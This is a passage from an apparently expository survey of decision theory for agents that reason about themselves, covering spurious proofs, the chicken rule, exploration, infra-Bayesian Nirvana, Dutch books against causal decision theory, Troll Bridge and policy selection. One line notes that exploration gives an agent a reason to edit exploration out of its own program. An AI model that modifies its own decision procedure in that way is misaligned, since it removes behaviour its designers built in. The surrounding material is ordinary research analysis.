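Proof search does not need the graph. The environment is a program, E(), that contains the agent's program, A(), so a proof about what E() returns accounts for every copy of the agent without needing a list of them. The procedure that Soares and Fallenstein describe takes both programs, a list of actions, and a list of outcomes sorted from best to worst. For each outcome o, starting with the best, it goes through each action a and checks whether Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves "if A() = a, then E() = o". It returns the first action for which there is such a proof, or the first action on the list if there is none.

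In the twin game, the procedure starts with the outcome 3 and finds no proof that either action leads to it. It moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. No real program could run the procedure, because no program can always tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein think this is forgivable because they intend the procedure as a definition of the best action.

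A more serious difficulty is that, in classical logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. An agent that can prove it won't take an action can therefore prove that the action leads to any outcome. Proof search then gives the action every value, unlike conditioning, which gives an impossible action no value.

The usual illustration is a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. (Barnett points to a discussion of it by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in 2014.) The environment pays whatever the agent takes. Suppose the agent has a list of claims, each giving a value to both actions, and acts on the first one that the axioms prove. At the top of its list is this claim, S:

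"If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

It looks false, but the agent can prove it, as follows.

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent will find it, compare $5 with $0, and take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. This argument uses only the agent's program and the payment rule, so the axioms can prove its conclusion.
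5. By Löb's theorem, whenever the axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S", they also prove S.

So S has a proof, and the agent takes the $5. This kind of proof is spurious. It makes an action look bad only because the agent doesn't take it, and the agent doesn't take it because of the proof. The steps are all valid, and S is true, since the agent never takes the $10.

The failure depends on the order of the list. The axioms also prove the sensible claim, that the $5 note brings $5 and the $10 note brings $10, and an agent that checked this claim first would take the $10. The best-first search avoids the failure in a similar way. For a payoff of $10, it first looks for a proof that taking the $5 brings $10. If it found one, the agent would take the $5 and get only $5, so the axioms would have proved something false. If the axioms prove only truths, there is no such proof, and the search goes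 on to find that taking the $10 brings $10. Soares and Fallenstein, who credit Benson-Tilsen, give the general version of this argument and say that it needs only the consistency of arithmetic, which is a weaker assumption than the one used here.

That protection applies only when an agent evaluates itself. Soares and Fallenstein also apply the search to another program, which always chooses Low from the options High, Medium and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. It is easy to prove from the axioms that this program doesn't choose Medium, and therefore that if it did, it would get 3. If the search checks Medium before High, it returns Medium as the program's best option. The false value isn't corrected, because the program doesn't act on the result.

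### Taking any action one has proved one won't take

An agent can protect itself from spurious proofs, regardless of the order in which it searches for proofs, by looking for a proof that it will not take some particular action before it compares actions. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. Forum writers call this the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses.

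Suppose the agent with S at the top of its list also has the rule, and its axioms prove S. The axioms also prove, from the payment rule, that taking the $10 brings $10. The agent can't get both $0 and $10, so the axioms prove that it doesn't take the $10. The rule then makes it take the $10, which means the axioms have proved a falsehood. An agent whose axioms prove only truths therefore never has to act against a proof. It finds no proof of S, moves on to the sensible claim, and takes the $10.

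The drawback is that the agent becomes unpredictable to anyone who reasons from the same axioms. Suppose the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only if it finds a proof, from those axioms, that the agent cooperates. Such a proof would also show that the agent doesn't defect, and the agent defects if it finds a proof of that. So no such proof exists, and the other player defects. A commenter under the forum post *Predictable Exploration* describes the rule as systematically cutting the logical links between the agent and whatever predicts it. The commenter notes that some of those links were useful, such as the one with a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma or with the troll in the Troll Bridge puzzle. Others are worth cutting. In matching pennies, one player wins by guessing the other's choice, so an agent whose choice is being guessed benefits from being unpredictable.

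Even with the rule, proof search returns an action only where the axioms determine that action's outcome. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this excludes environments with randomness and some in which other agents search for proofs about this one. To maximize expected utility, the agent would have to condition on A() = a, which has probability zero if the agent does not take a.

### Exploring at random

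A logical inductor can put a price on claims that the agent has neither proved nor refuted, so it can deal with chance. The price of "I take a" must be kept above zero, usually through exploration. At each decision, the agent picks one of its k actions at random with some small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest conditional value, calculated from the market's prices. Each action then has a probability of at least ε/k. As long as the market can't predict the random choice, an action's price can't stay much below ε/k, because a trader who kept buying the underpriced shares would profit without limit.

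Suppose the agent explores with probability ε = 0.01 and otherwise habitually takes the $5. When it explores, it takes the $10 half the time, so it takes the $10 about once in 200 occasions and gets $10 each time. Traders who bet that taking the $10 brings nothing lose money on those occasions, and the conditional value of taking it approaches $10. The agent then starts habitually taking the $10. A bet that is conditional on an action is called off when the agent doesn't take the action, so without exploration nobody would have lost a bet on what the $10 brings, and the market could have priced it at $0 forever.

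This remedy requires many similar occasions, so an agent that meets Omega once has little to learn from. Exploration also makes the agent take the $5 once in 200 occasions even after it has settled on the $10, which gives it a reason to edit exploration out of its own program.

Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketches a scheme for logical inductors (also called Garrabrant inductors) that never divides by an action's probability. Each trader receives a possible action as input and bets on what would happen if the agent took it. The market therefore produces a separate set of beliefs for every action, and each action has a value however improbable it is. But the scheme scores traders only on their bets for the action the agent took, so nothing penalizes bad forecasts about the other actions. Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to suffer from spurious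 counterfactuals and offers it as a natural baseline.

### When exploring changes the consequences

Random actions give the agent real data, but the data are about actions taken at random. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the general worry with an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and takes the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the better action, the agent has been damaged and would pay a good deal to have itself reset, so the better action looks worse. The conditional value is defined here, but it is misleading because it reflects what could have made the agent act that way.

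Deliberate exploration helps with the problem of cosmic rays. If the agent explores on one occasion in a hundred and rays strike on one in a billion, an unusual action almost certainly came from exploration, and the agent has no reason to think itself damaged. But the agent is now conditioning on having explored, which can also affect the value it gives the action. *Predictable Exploration* objects that the agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, while in some problems the outcome depends on the prediction.

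In this version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds $100, and Omega puts $1,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent will leave the small one. Omega knows the agent's habits but can't foresee the agent's random choices.

| The agent's habit | Large box | Usual payoff | Payoff from exploring the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | Empty | $100 | $0 |
| Leave the small box | Full | $1,000 | $1,100 |

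Whatever its habit, the agent finds that taking both boxes brings $100 more. An agent that starts by leaving the small box therefore learns to take both, and its income falls from $1,000 to $100, even though all its observations were accurate. If Omega could also foresee the random choices, the agent would find by exploring that leaving the small box brings $1,000 and taking both brings $100, so it would learn to leave the small box.

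One response is to explore over whole policies. In the button game, exploring at each press separately makes green look worthless, as separate trembles do. If the agent instead draws a complete table at random, it sometimes gets two greens and learns that they pay $10. But the number of tables soon becomes a problem. With 1,024 tables and ε = 0.01, the agent would try each one about once in 100,000 rounds.

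Drawing a whole policy table at random still doesn't help with Omega if Omega can't predict the draw. *Predictable Exploration* therefore suggests exploring in a way that others can predict, for instance by using a simple pseudorandom sequence. Exploring individual actions predictably would be enough in Newcomb's problem, but it does badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an opponent who foresees that the agent will cooperate can defect, and the agent learns to defect as well. The post therefore has the agent explore whole policies predictably.

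The post's example is a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. An opponent who sees that the agent is about to run NicerBot does best to cooperate. The hope is that the agent will earn well on those rounds and start running NicerBot on ordinary rounds too. But the post reports that two standard kinds of logical-inductor agent would still defect against NicerBot, and that a shrewder player might defect to teach the agent to adopt a more generous policy.

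Predictable exploration may also bring back the original problem. If the agent's own market can predict the exploration, it can predict the action, and the conditional values of the other actions may again be undefined or worthless. The post's remedy is to use the market to choose a policy after only a short run, with some exploration that the market cannot yet predict. The market then runs for much longer, and the policy turns its later beliefs into an action. Other agents that have computed for longer than the early market can still predict the exploration.

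The drawback is that a less informed market makes the important choice. The post leaves open what counts as "the earliest stage which we are OK giving power", and describes the whole idea as one that hasn't got very far.

### The Nirvana device

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses need not include an exact description of the world. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) credits it to Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. Roughly, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The agent judges each policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set, as if an adversary nicknamed Murphy had chosen it.

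The forum post *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* formally sets out how the theory represents a predictor. For each policy the agent might have, there is an environment in which the predictor has already predicted that policy. If the agent departs from the prediction, it receives an observation called Nirvana, which ends the history and counts as infinite reward. Murphy chooses the environment that is worst for the agent, so he always avoids one that leads to Nirvana. This leaves him only an environment in which the prediction is correct.

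In counterfactual mugging with stakes of $10 and $100, there are two such environments:

| The agent's policy | Omega predicted "pay" | Omega predicted "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $45 | ∞ | $45 |
| Refuse when asked | ∞ | $0 | $0 |

If the agent pays although Omega predicted a refusal, it contradicts the prediction whenever the coin lands heads. This gives it a 50% chance of an infinite reward, so paying has infinite expected value in that environment. The worst case for paying is therefore the environment in which Omega predicted payment, so the agent chooses to pay. No value in the table is calculated by dividing by the probability that the agent pays, so the agent's certainty about its own choice doesn't leave any value undefined.

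Crossing out the two infinite entries would give the same answer. The advantage of keeping them is that each environment stays an ordinary one, in which the agent can take any action and something definite happens. But as with a causal graph, someone had to specify in advance what the world does under each policy, and the $45 and the $0 come from that specification. The device also relies on worst-case reasoning, because an agent that gave each environment a probability of one half would assign both policies infinite expected value and could not choose between them.

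The reward has to be very large. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* also mentions a version in which Nirvana gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. This makes the mathematics cleaner, but the reward is too weak if the predictor is concerned with situations that are very unlikely or very far in the future. Using a finite bonus B instead of ∞ shows why. With a fair coin, paying in the environment that predicted refusal is worth B/2, and B must exceed $90 for Murphy to prefer the correct prediction. If the coin lands heads once in a hundred times, paying is worth $98.90 when Omega predicts it, so B must exceed $9,890.

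Even an infinite reward has no effect if the situation has probability zero. In one version of Transparent Newcomb, Omega fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one *full*. Suppose the agent would leave it, but Murphy picks the environment that predicted otherwise. The large box is then empty, so the agent has no chance to contradict the prediction and reach Nirvana, and it takes the $100 in the small box. The worst case for an agent that would take both boxes is also $100, so the two policies tie. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* breaks the tie by allowing Nirvana an arbitrarily small but nonzero probability, even where the ordinary probability is zero. The wrong prediction is then infinitely good for the agent, so Murphy avoids it, and leaving the small box is worth $1,000 while taking both is worth $100.

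## Whether counterfactual values must equal conditional ones

A causal graph, or a specification of what the world does under each policy, may give an action a value that differs from its conditional value. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), a self-described rough write-up, Demski argues that the two values must be equal for any action the agent might really take, because a Dutch book can exploit any difference. He calls a value "counterfactual" if it comes from supposing that the agent takes an action, whether the supposition follows physical causes, logical connections or something else.

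### Selling a bet and buying it back

Demski first tried the argument on Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death predicts where a traveller will go and waits there. The values are easier to calculate in a version with money. The agent opens one of two boxes, and a perfect predictor has put $10 in the one it expects the agent to leave closed. The box the agent opens is always empty, so the conditional value of opening the left box is $0.

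A causal agent reasons that the money is already in place and that its choice can't move it. If it thinks it is equally likely to open either box, the money is equally likely to be in either, so opening the left box has a counterfactual value of 0.5 × $10 = $5. Opening the right box has the same value, so the agent has no reason to change its 50/50 odds.

Before the choice, a bookmaker offers the agent a bet for $2. The bet is void if the agent opens the right box. If the agent opens the left box, the bookmaker pays $5 minus whatever is inside. Then, as part of the choice itself, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $1.

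| When the agent values the bet | Calculation | Value | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.5 × (5 − 0) | $2.50 | Buys for $2 |
| While choosing, if it opens left | 5 − 5 | $0 | Sells for $1 |
| While choosing, if it opens right | Void | $0 | Sells for $1 |

The agent loses $1 whichever box it opens. It uses its ordinary probabilities to value the purchase, which is not part of the choice, but values the sale counterfactually because the sale is part of the choice.

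The same trick works for any action with probability p, counterfactual value C and conditional value E. The bookmaker writes a bet that is void unless the agent takes the action. It pays C minus the agent's utility if C is larger than E, and the agent's utility minus C if E is larger. The bet is worth p × |C − E| to the agent before the choice and nothing during it.

An agent with foresight might refuse the $2 bet because it can see that it will later sell the bet at a loss. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a version of the argument that Demski has since replaced, addresses this by having the bookmaker make the later offer whether or not the agent took the earlier one. An agent that skipped the purchase would still accept $1 while choosing, in return for a promise to pay out on the bet, because its counterfactual estimate is that the promise costs nothing. Before choosing, however, it expects the promise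 to cost $2.50, for a net loss of $1.50. Buying the bet first limits the loss to $1, so even an agent with foresight buys it.

Two papers in philosophy journals make related arguments. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single choice in which following causal decision theory loses money on average, and extend it to a Dutch book over time. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) uses a generalized form of Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about someone who is woken once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking. It argues that causal decision theory goes wrong by letting the choice depend on outcomes the agent knows are impossible. This explanation fits the two boxes well, since the $5 is half of a prize the agent knows it will never find.

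### What the bookmaker needs

The bookmaker needs to know only p, C and E, which the agent also knows. It doesn't have to predict which box the agent will open.

The argument requires that the bets change nothing else. Adding a bet gives the agent four options instead of two, because it can sell or keep the bet with either box. Demski assumes that the total probability of opening the left box stays the same, and that the agent doesn't expect buying the bet to change its later choice or cause some disaster. One critic objected that a bet on one's own action can easily change the action. Demski answers that the stakes can be made too small to outweigh anything else, but he concedes that this isn't fully convincing and that different laws of probability might apply to things an agent controls. Even tiny stakes could matter in the two-box game, where the options are exactly tied, but the tie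 remains because the agent thinks the bet is worthless when it chooses and can collect the $1 with either box.

A certain loss may not prove that an agent is irrational when the bets are spread over time. Mahtani (2015) argues in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* that an agent is incoherent if and only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch book arguments for the axioms of probability pass this test, but the one for Reflection, a principle connecting present beliefs with expected future ones, fails. Demski's Dutch book also depends on comparing an agent's valuations at two different times, so someone who distrusts such comparisons can resist it.

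Demski himself questions what the argument favours. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), he observes that causal and evidential decision theory both violate dynamic consistency, since an agent following either can disagree with its own earlier plans. He asks why one should single out the violation that occurs only under causal decision theory. An agent worried about such disagreements seems to have a better reason to become updateless than to adopt evidential decision theory. Demski no longer endorses the post's overall direction, but he stands by most of its particular observations.

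### As the probability goes to zero

The bookmaker's profit can't exceed p × |C − E|, so it shrinks as the action becomes less likely. In Newcomb's problem with boxes of $100 and $1,000, suppose the agent leaves the small box with probability p and Omega foresees even its random choices. Leaving the small box has a conditional value of $1,000. If the agent holds the contents of the large box fixed, the counterfactual value is $1,000p. The most it can lose is therefore $1,000p(1 − p), which is $9.90 when p is 0.01, about ten cents when p is 0.0001, and nothing when p is zero. Demski suggests that a theory that allows small losses, as logical induction does, might permit a larger and longer-lasting gap between the two values for unlikely actions.

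If the small probability comes only from exploration, the loss may not be certain either. The agent decides to take both boxes and sell the bet, but a random choice occasionally makes it leave the small box while still holding the bet, which then pays out. Demski replies that a decision theory's recommendations should be good for exploring agents too, and that the recommendation here is to make a losing pair of trades.

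If an action has probability zero, nobody would pay anything for the bet, and the action's conditional value is undefined. A defender of causal decision theory can also argue that an agent which has calculated the values of its options knows which is highest, and so knows what it will do. The two values then have to match only for the action it takes, and nobody disputes that they do. Demski accepts this but says the defender must then give up even odds in Death in Damascus, because an agent that knows its action can't have them. He also thinks that realistic agents are usually unsure what they will do.

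He has tried to extend the argument to actions with probability zero. The bookmaker pays the agent a little to hold a bet on such an action. When the agent considers the action, it would rather pay to cancel the bet than keep it if it took the action. But the agent doesn't take the action, so the bookmaker can't collect. The preference also isn't evidence against counterfactuals in particular, because any agent would accept 50 cents to hold a bet that costs $5 in a case it has ruled out, and would pay $1 to be rid of the bet if it supposed itself in that case.

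Some problems force an action's probability to be zero. In the version of Transparent Newcomb where Omega fills the large box only for agents who would then leave the small one, an agent that sees a full box never takes both. Exploration doesn't help, because a perfect Omega foresees it too. (*CDT=EDT=UDT* swaps the two actions when it introduces this point, but its later analysis uses the version described here.) A logical-inductor agent becomes certain that it leaves the small box whenever it sees the large one full. But because no bet on taking both is ever settled, its designer can make it choose either action by giving money to a trader who bets that taking both would be disastrous or to one who bets that it would be wonderful.

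Demski thinks this agent has evidence it isn't using. It could run its own program on the input "full box", find that the program takes both boxes, and notice that in every such round the real box was empty. He had no algorithm that learned from it. Without one, the Dutch book constrains an updateless agent's values only where the ratio formula already gives them.

### Troll Bridge

Demski rejects the view that an agent should simply calculate conditional values and act on them. His reason is a problem called Troll Bridge, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat.

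An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10, but if the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. The agent chooses the action with the higher conditional value and stays if they tie. It also follows a form of the chicken rule, which makes it immediately take any action to which it gives probability zero. The troll counts crossing under that rule as crossing for a bad reason. The agent is certain of whatever its axioms prove and gives probability zero to exactly the statements they refute.

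Like the spurious proof about the $5 and $10 notes, the argument uses Löb's theorem, by which the axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S" only when they also prove S. If S is "0 = 1", for example, the conditional means that the axioms never prove 0 = 1. Consistent axioms therefore can't prove their own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Now let S be "If I cross, I get −10."

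1. Suppose S has a proof and the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of S, so unless crossing has probability zero, its conditional value is −10.
3. Staying is worth 0, so the agent didn't cross because crossing looked better. It must have given crossing probability zero and crossed under the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true. This follows from the programs of the agent and the troll, so the axioms can prove it.
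6. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove S.

The agent is therefore certain that crossing would bring −10, and it stays. (The chicken rule doesn't rescue it, because consistent axioms never prove that an agent with this rule stays.)

Even if the explosion lost the agent only 0.000001, the proof would still hold and the agent would still give up the 10, so it isn't weighing a risk. The result doesn't depend on a pessimistic prior either. Demski contrasts this with a troll that only punishes exploration, which a simple learning agent can get past if it starts out optimistic enough about crossing.

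He also says that a logical-inductor agent could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. He left out the details, and one commenter doubted that the argument works when a trader with most of the market's money is determined to cross.

The problem first appeared without the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In that version, action 1 gives the agent 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always gives it 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof that this would give it 10. It takes action 2, which is reasonable for an agent that can't prove its axioms consistent. But the axioms also prove "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", which seems wrong.

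That proof relies on an easily missed step, showing that the axioms prove the agent takes action 1. Proving both that action 1 pays 10 *if taken* and that it pays 0 *if taken* isn't enough for a contradiction, because both statements are true if the agent doesn't take action 1. Whenever the agent does take action 1, the axioms can prove that it does, because its search has found a proof and checking that proof is a finite calculation.

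According to *A Counterexample*, the error is to reason from the action back to its cause. The proof starts by assuming that the agent acts and ends with a conclusion about why it must have done so, much as an evidential agent in the Smoking Lesion infers from its own smoking that it has the lesion. The inference is logically valid, but someone asking what an action would bring about wants to follow only its effects. An intervention on a causal graph does this, but the paper points out that logic has no good equivalent.

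### Getting across the bridge

Step 2 fails if the agent treats proofs as less than conclusive, so that it isn't certain of S after finding a proof. But an agent that ignores proofs easily loses money to anyone who bets on them, and Demski sees no principled reason to accept that loss in this case alone.

Eisenstat saw Troll Bridge as a reason to separate counterfactual values from conditional ones. Demski resisted at first because he wanted to know which counterfactuals were correct, but he gradually came to think this was the wrong question. Probability theory made progress by letting people hold many different beliefs and requiring only that each person's beliefs fit together. For example, the probabilities of A and not-A must add up to 1. On the subjectivist view, a theory of counterfactuals should likewise allow a wide range of them and impose only coherence constraints. Branch independence,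 under which a choice at one observation carries no information about the choice at another, would be one of many such constraints.

The single main axiom of the most permissive version is that if C(A | B) and B are both true, then A must be true, where C(A | B) means "A would be true if B were". The agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking the action. It needs no chicken rule or forced exploration, and it experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the utility it gives up, whereas an agent that explores at random would eventually press a button that destroys the world. On Troll Bridge, a proof of S lowers the conditional value of crossing but needn't lower the counterfactual value, so the agent can cross because crossing looks good.

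This freedom leaves the agent open to the Dutch book. Demski also thinks it may prevent the agent from learning. Suppose that in repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, most traders in the agent's market believe that the choice can't affect the large box, while a few believe that leaving the small box brings $1,000 and taking both brings $100. On one round the agent leaves the small box and gets $1,000. The market value of leaving the small box now has to be $1,000, but the value of taking both is $1,100, because most traders think the large box would have been full anyway. The few traders lose the money they bet on taking both being worth $100, even though they were right about every payoff the agent received. If their bet had been conditional on the agent taking both, it would have been refunded. Demski presents this as a conjecture for others to check.

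Demski prefers a more restrictive theory, in which the two values converge when the agent gets good feedback but a proof doesn't force them to be equal. Suppose both values are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If S had a proof, the conditional value of crossing would fall to −10. The counterfactual value would stay at 10, so the agent would cross for a good reason and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Step 5 therefore fails, Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and there is no proof of S. The conditional value never has to fall, so the two values are in fact equal and a bookmaker has nothing to exploit. Demski has not written down the theory's constraints.

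The troll could instead punish anyone whose counterfactual values would differ from their conditional ones. One critic thought such a difference is a bad reason for crossing, and if the troll agrees, the proof works again. Demski answers that this troll blows up the bridge for everyone who disagrees with evidential decision theory, and evidential agents don't cross. Since nobody can cross safely, refusing is no longer a mistake.

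Another possibility is to keep conditional bets but change how they work. A logical inductor builds a bet on A given B out of bets on "A and B" and "not B", so a proof of "if B, then A" immediately fixes its price. Demski imagines a basic contract that pays if A and B are both true and is refunded if B is false, but whose price doesn't have to change in response to such a proof. If crossing never ended badly in practice, the market could keep pricing it favourably. But this gives up the ratio formula even where B has positive probability, which is further than philosophers go when they reject it only as a definition. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, because refunded bets provide little evidence about actions that never happen.

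### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* begins with a robot that learns its own source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. If the robot believes it could have taken action Y instead, it seems to have to consider a world in which A returns Y, which is logically impossible.

Taylor's *counterfactual nonrealism* denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before acting, a robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from taking X and what follows from taking Y. Once it knows which action it will take, conditionals about the other action become trivially true and so useless. This makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because the two may know different things about what that choice is. Spurious proofs are also a danger. The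 robot also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, because it reasons from everything it has learned so far.

Demski objects that "if I see o, I do a" is the wrong thing to condition on. He thinks it makes more sense to condition on the agent's program returning a on input o, as UDT does, but that this already assumes facts about what the agent would do in other circumstances. Taylor replies that conditioning on such a statement is still a conditional, not a counterfactual. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true given that Kennedy was killed, whereas "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much stronger claim. *Counterfactuals and Abduction* (2021) draws the same grammatical contrast between "if Pennie is at that bus stop, she is wearing a hat" and "if Pennie were at that bus stop, she would be wearing a hat".

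Demski isn't persuaded, and proposes as a test that a real counterfactual can be true or false whether or not its condition is met. In the version of counterfactual mugging where Omega asks for money on heads, if the coin has landed tails, "if heads, I pay" is trivially true and the probability of paying given heads is undefined. But "my program returns 'pay' on the input 'heads'" can still be true or false, so by this test it is a counterfactual. Taylor answers that what a program returns on a given input is just a fact of logic. That seems right, and it lets a nonrealist use UDT's conditions without contradiction, but only while the agent is unsure what its program returns.

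Taylor now prefers the other alternative, *policy-dependent source code*. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, say B, and it would have seen B when it looked. This requires no impossible world, and a proof that A returns X is harmless because the robot's code would not be A if it took Y. The drawback is that what the robot sees can depend on its whole policy, including actions it hasn't yet taken. Barnett's policy node also has the agent suppose a different decision procedure, but Taylor's version conflicts with the ordinary idea that observations depend only on earlier actions.

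Demski worries that this supposition also changes the past, since someone must have written B. Suppose a robot has chosen between two paths many times, and the left path has always yielded 10 and the right one 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having a program that goes right despite that record. Perhaps most such programs exist in worlds where the record is a fluke and the right path usually yields 100. The robot would then go right because of the path's value in those worlds, even though it yields only 5 in the robot's own.

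Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals require supposing something even stranger, that a program which maximizes its payoff chooses the worse path. It is easier to believe that one's program isn't a pure maximizer. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail on such cases. Taylor grants that the theory isn't fully worked out and that it doesn't determine which program the robot should imagine in place of A.

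## Selecting a policy with limited computation

UDT 1.1 needs a value for every policy, including those the agent will not follow. Even if each value were well defined, there would usually be too many to calculate. An agent that has received n yes-or-no signals is in one of 2^n possible situations. With two actions available in each situation, it has 2^(2^n) policies to compare.

| Signals received | Situations | Policy points | Policies |
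|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

UDT 1.0 evaluates only the two actions available in the agent's present situation, so it does not have to evaluate every policy. However, it can fail to coordinate the agent's actions across situations.

Diffractor (2024), in the forum series *UDT1.01*, argues that no search method avoids the problem in general. For any policy, one can describe an environment that rewards the agent for following it and punishes every departure. A search that skipped that policy would miss the reward. Describing such environments takes as much space as listing the policies, because the description must give the probability of each next signal under every policy. UDT 1.1 treats all of this as part of the prior. Diffractor objects in the first post that a supposedly updateless theory then starts with a huge amount of data, and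 nobody has explained where the data came from.

A real agent would have to work out such things by thinking, but in doing so it would also learn facts it may do better not to act on, such as how Omega's coin landed.

### Choosing early and acting late

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) works out the two-stage scheme suggested in *Predictable Exploration*. To act on the nth problem in a series, the agent first runs a logical inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. It uses the inductor's prices at that stage to choose a program from a list. Then it continues running the inductor to step n and feeds the later prices into the chosen program, which returns an action.

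The program is the agent's policy, and the late prices are its observation. A short program can respond to an enormous number of possible price lists, so the agent doesn't have to specify an action for each list separately. One such program takes the action with the highest conditional value according to the late prices.

The early market also hasn't computed which program the agent will choose, so it can give each program a positive probability. The ratio formula then gives each program a value. Occasional exploration that the early market can't predict keeps these probabilities above zero.

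Suppose Omega replaces its coin with a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays $100 to an agent that would have paid on even. Let h be the early price of "the digit is even". A program that pays is worth

100(1 − h) − 10h = 100 − 110h

and one that refuses is worth nothing. An inductor that has run for a while but can't yet calculate the digit prices the claim at about one half, so paying is worth $45 and the agent selects a program that pays. By step n, the market has calculated the digit. If it is even, h is now 1, and an agent choosing at this point would value paying at −$10 and refuse. The program selected earlier pays anyway.

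The agent pays as long as h is below 10/11. If f(n) is so large that the early market has already calculated the digit, the agent refuses. If f(n) is too small, the market's prices don't yet reflect that about half of such digits are even. The market may then price the claim at 0.95, or predict that paying will lead to some unrelated disaster. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing f. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and they take longer to apply if f grows more slowly. If f(n) were the base-2 logarithm of n, and the market needed 1,000 steps to reach reasonable prices, the agent would not choose sensibly until problem number 2^1000.

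The list of programs also has to grow slowly, because the highest estimate on a long list of poorly understood programs is likely to be too high, and traders need time to correct such errors by betting.

In another puzzle, Agent Simulates Predictor, the choice of f depends on the predictor's computing power. The predictor puts $1,000 in the large box of Newcomb's problem if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will leave the $100 box. It can't run the inductor for as many steps as the agent can, so the agent can eventually calculate what the predictor did, and from then on taking both boxes looks $100 better. But if the agent selects its program early enough, the predictor can repeat the selection and respond to the result. The best program then leaves the small box just over 95% of the time, and one that leaves it 96% of the time earns $1,004 on average.

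Some knowledge arrives so early that no choice of f avoids it. In another example, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it would plant flowers. Planting leaves the agent somewhat worse off, but never existing would be worse, so planting is the better policy for an agent that doesn't yet know whether it exists. But if the inductor starts with axioms about the agent or with its sense data, even a very early market may already reflect the agent's existence, and planting then appears to harm the agent for no benefit.

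Nor does a slow f solve Troll Bridge, where a proof by Löb's theorem persuades the agent not to cross. Any f that keeps growing eventually gives the early market time to find the proof. (Demski presents this as a sketch whose details he hadn't checked. To the objection that a rich trader might insist on crossing, he answers that a market which accepts proofs at once would bankrupt that trader.)

One commenter suggested adding a stage, so that a very early market determines how a slightly later one selects the program. A later reply points out that each added stage gives more protection against learning something too soon, but also bases the first decision on a market with even less information.

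Demski thinks the method changes what we should expect from a theory of counterfactuals. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and see how each one does. An agent inside the problem can do something similar by going back to a stage at which it didn't know its own choice and conditioning on its possible choices from there. This gives it off-policy values, but they may differ between stages, and no stage's values are *the* correct ones.

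### Observations the agent can't plan for

In Demski's scheme, a program chosen at one early stage controls everything that happens later. Diffractor tries to give later thinking more influence, and starts by dividing observations into two kinds. An observation is *plannable* if the agent could have written a row for it in a table beforehand, as it could for a cloudy sky. It is *unplanned* if the agent didn't or couldn't write one. Unplanned observations are mostly results of the agent's own calculations, such as its estimate of an umbrella's value or of how a choice in one situation affects another.

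Adding rows for the calculations doesn't fully solve the problem, because it makes the table much bigger, and filling in the new rows takes more calculations whose results are also unplanned.

There is something to be gained by leaving such choices until later. In the umbrella example, the best fixed action is worth 8, while waiting to see the sky is worth 8.6, because the agent can match its action to what it sees. The same holds for the results of calculations:

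max over a of E[value of a] ≤ E[max over a of value of a]

The left side is the value of choosing one action in advance, and the right side is the value of choosing after the calculation. The inequality assumes that choosing late doesn't itself change anything. That assumption fails with Omega, because an agent that waits until it knows the digit will refuse to pay. Diffractor wants a rule that uses unplanned information and never does worse than a plan that ignores it.

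### Local affineness and influence measures

Since no method works in every environment, Diffractor restricts the environments. In a *locally affine* environment, changes that the agent makes to its policy in different places have effects that add up. With two possible signals and two actions, 0 and 1, the condition for each situation h is

P(the next signal after h is 1) = c + Σ m(h′) × p(h′)

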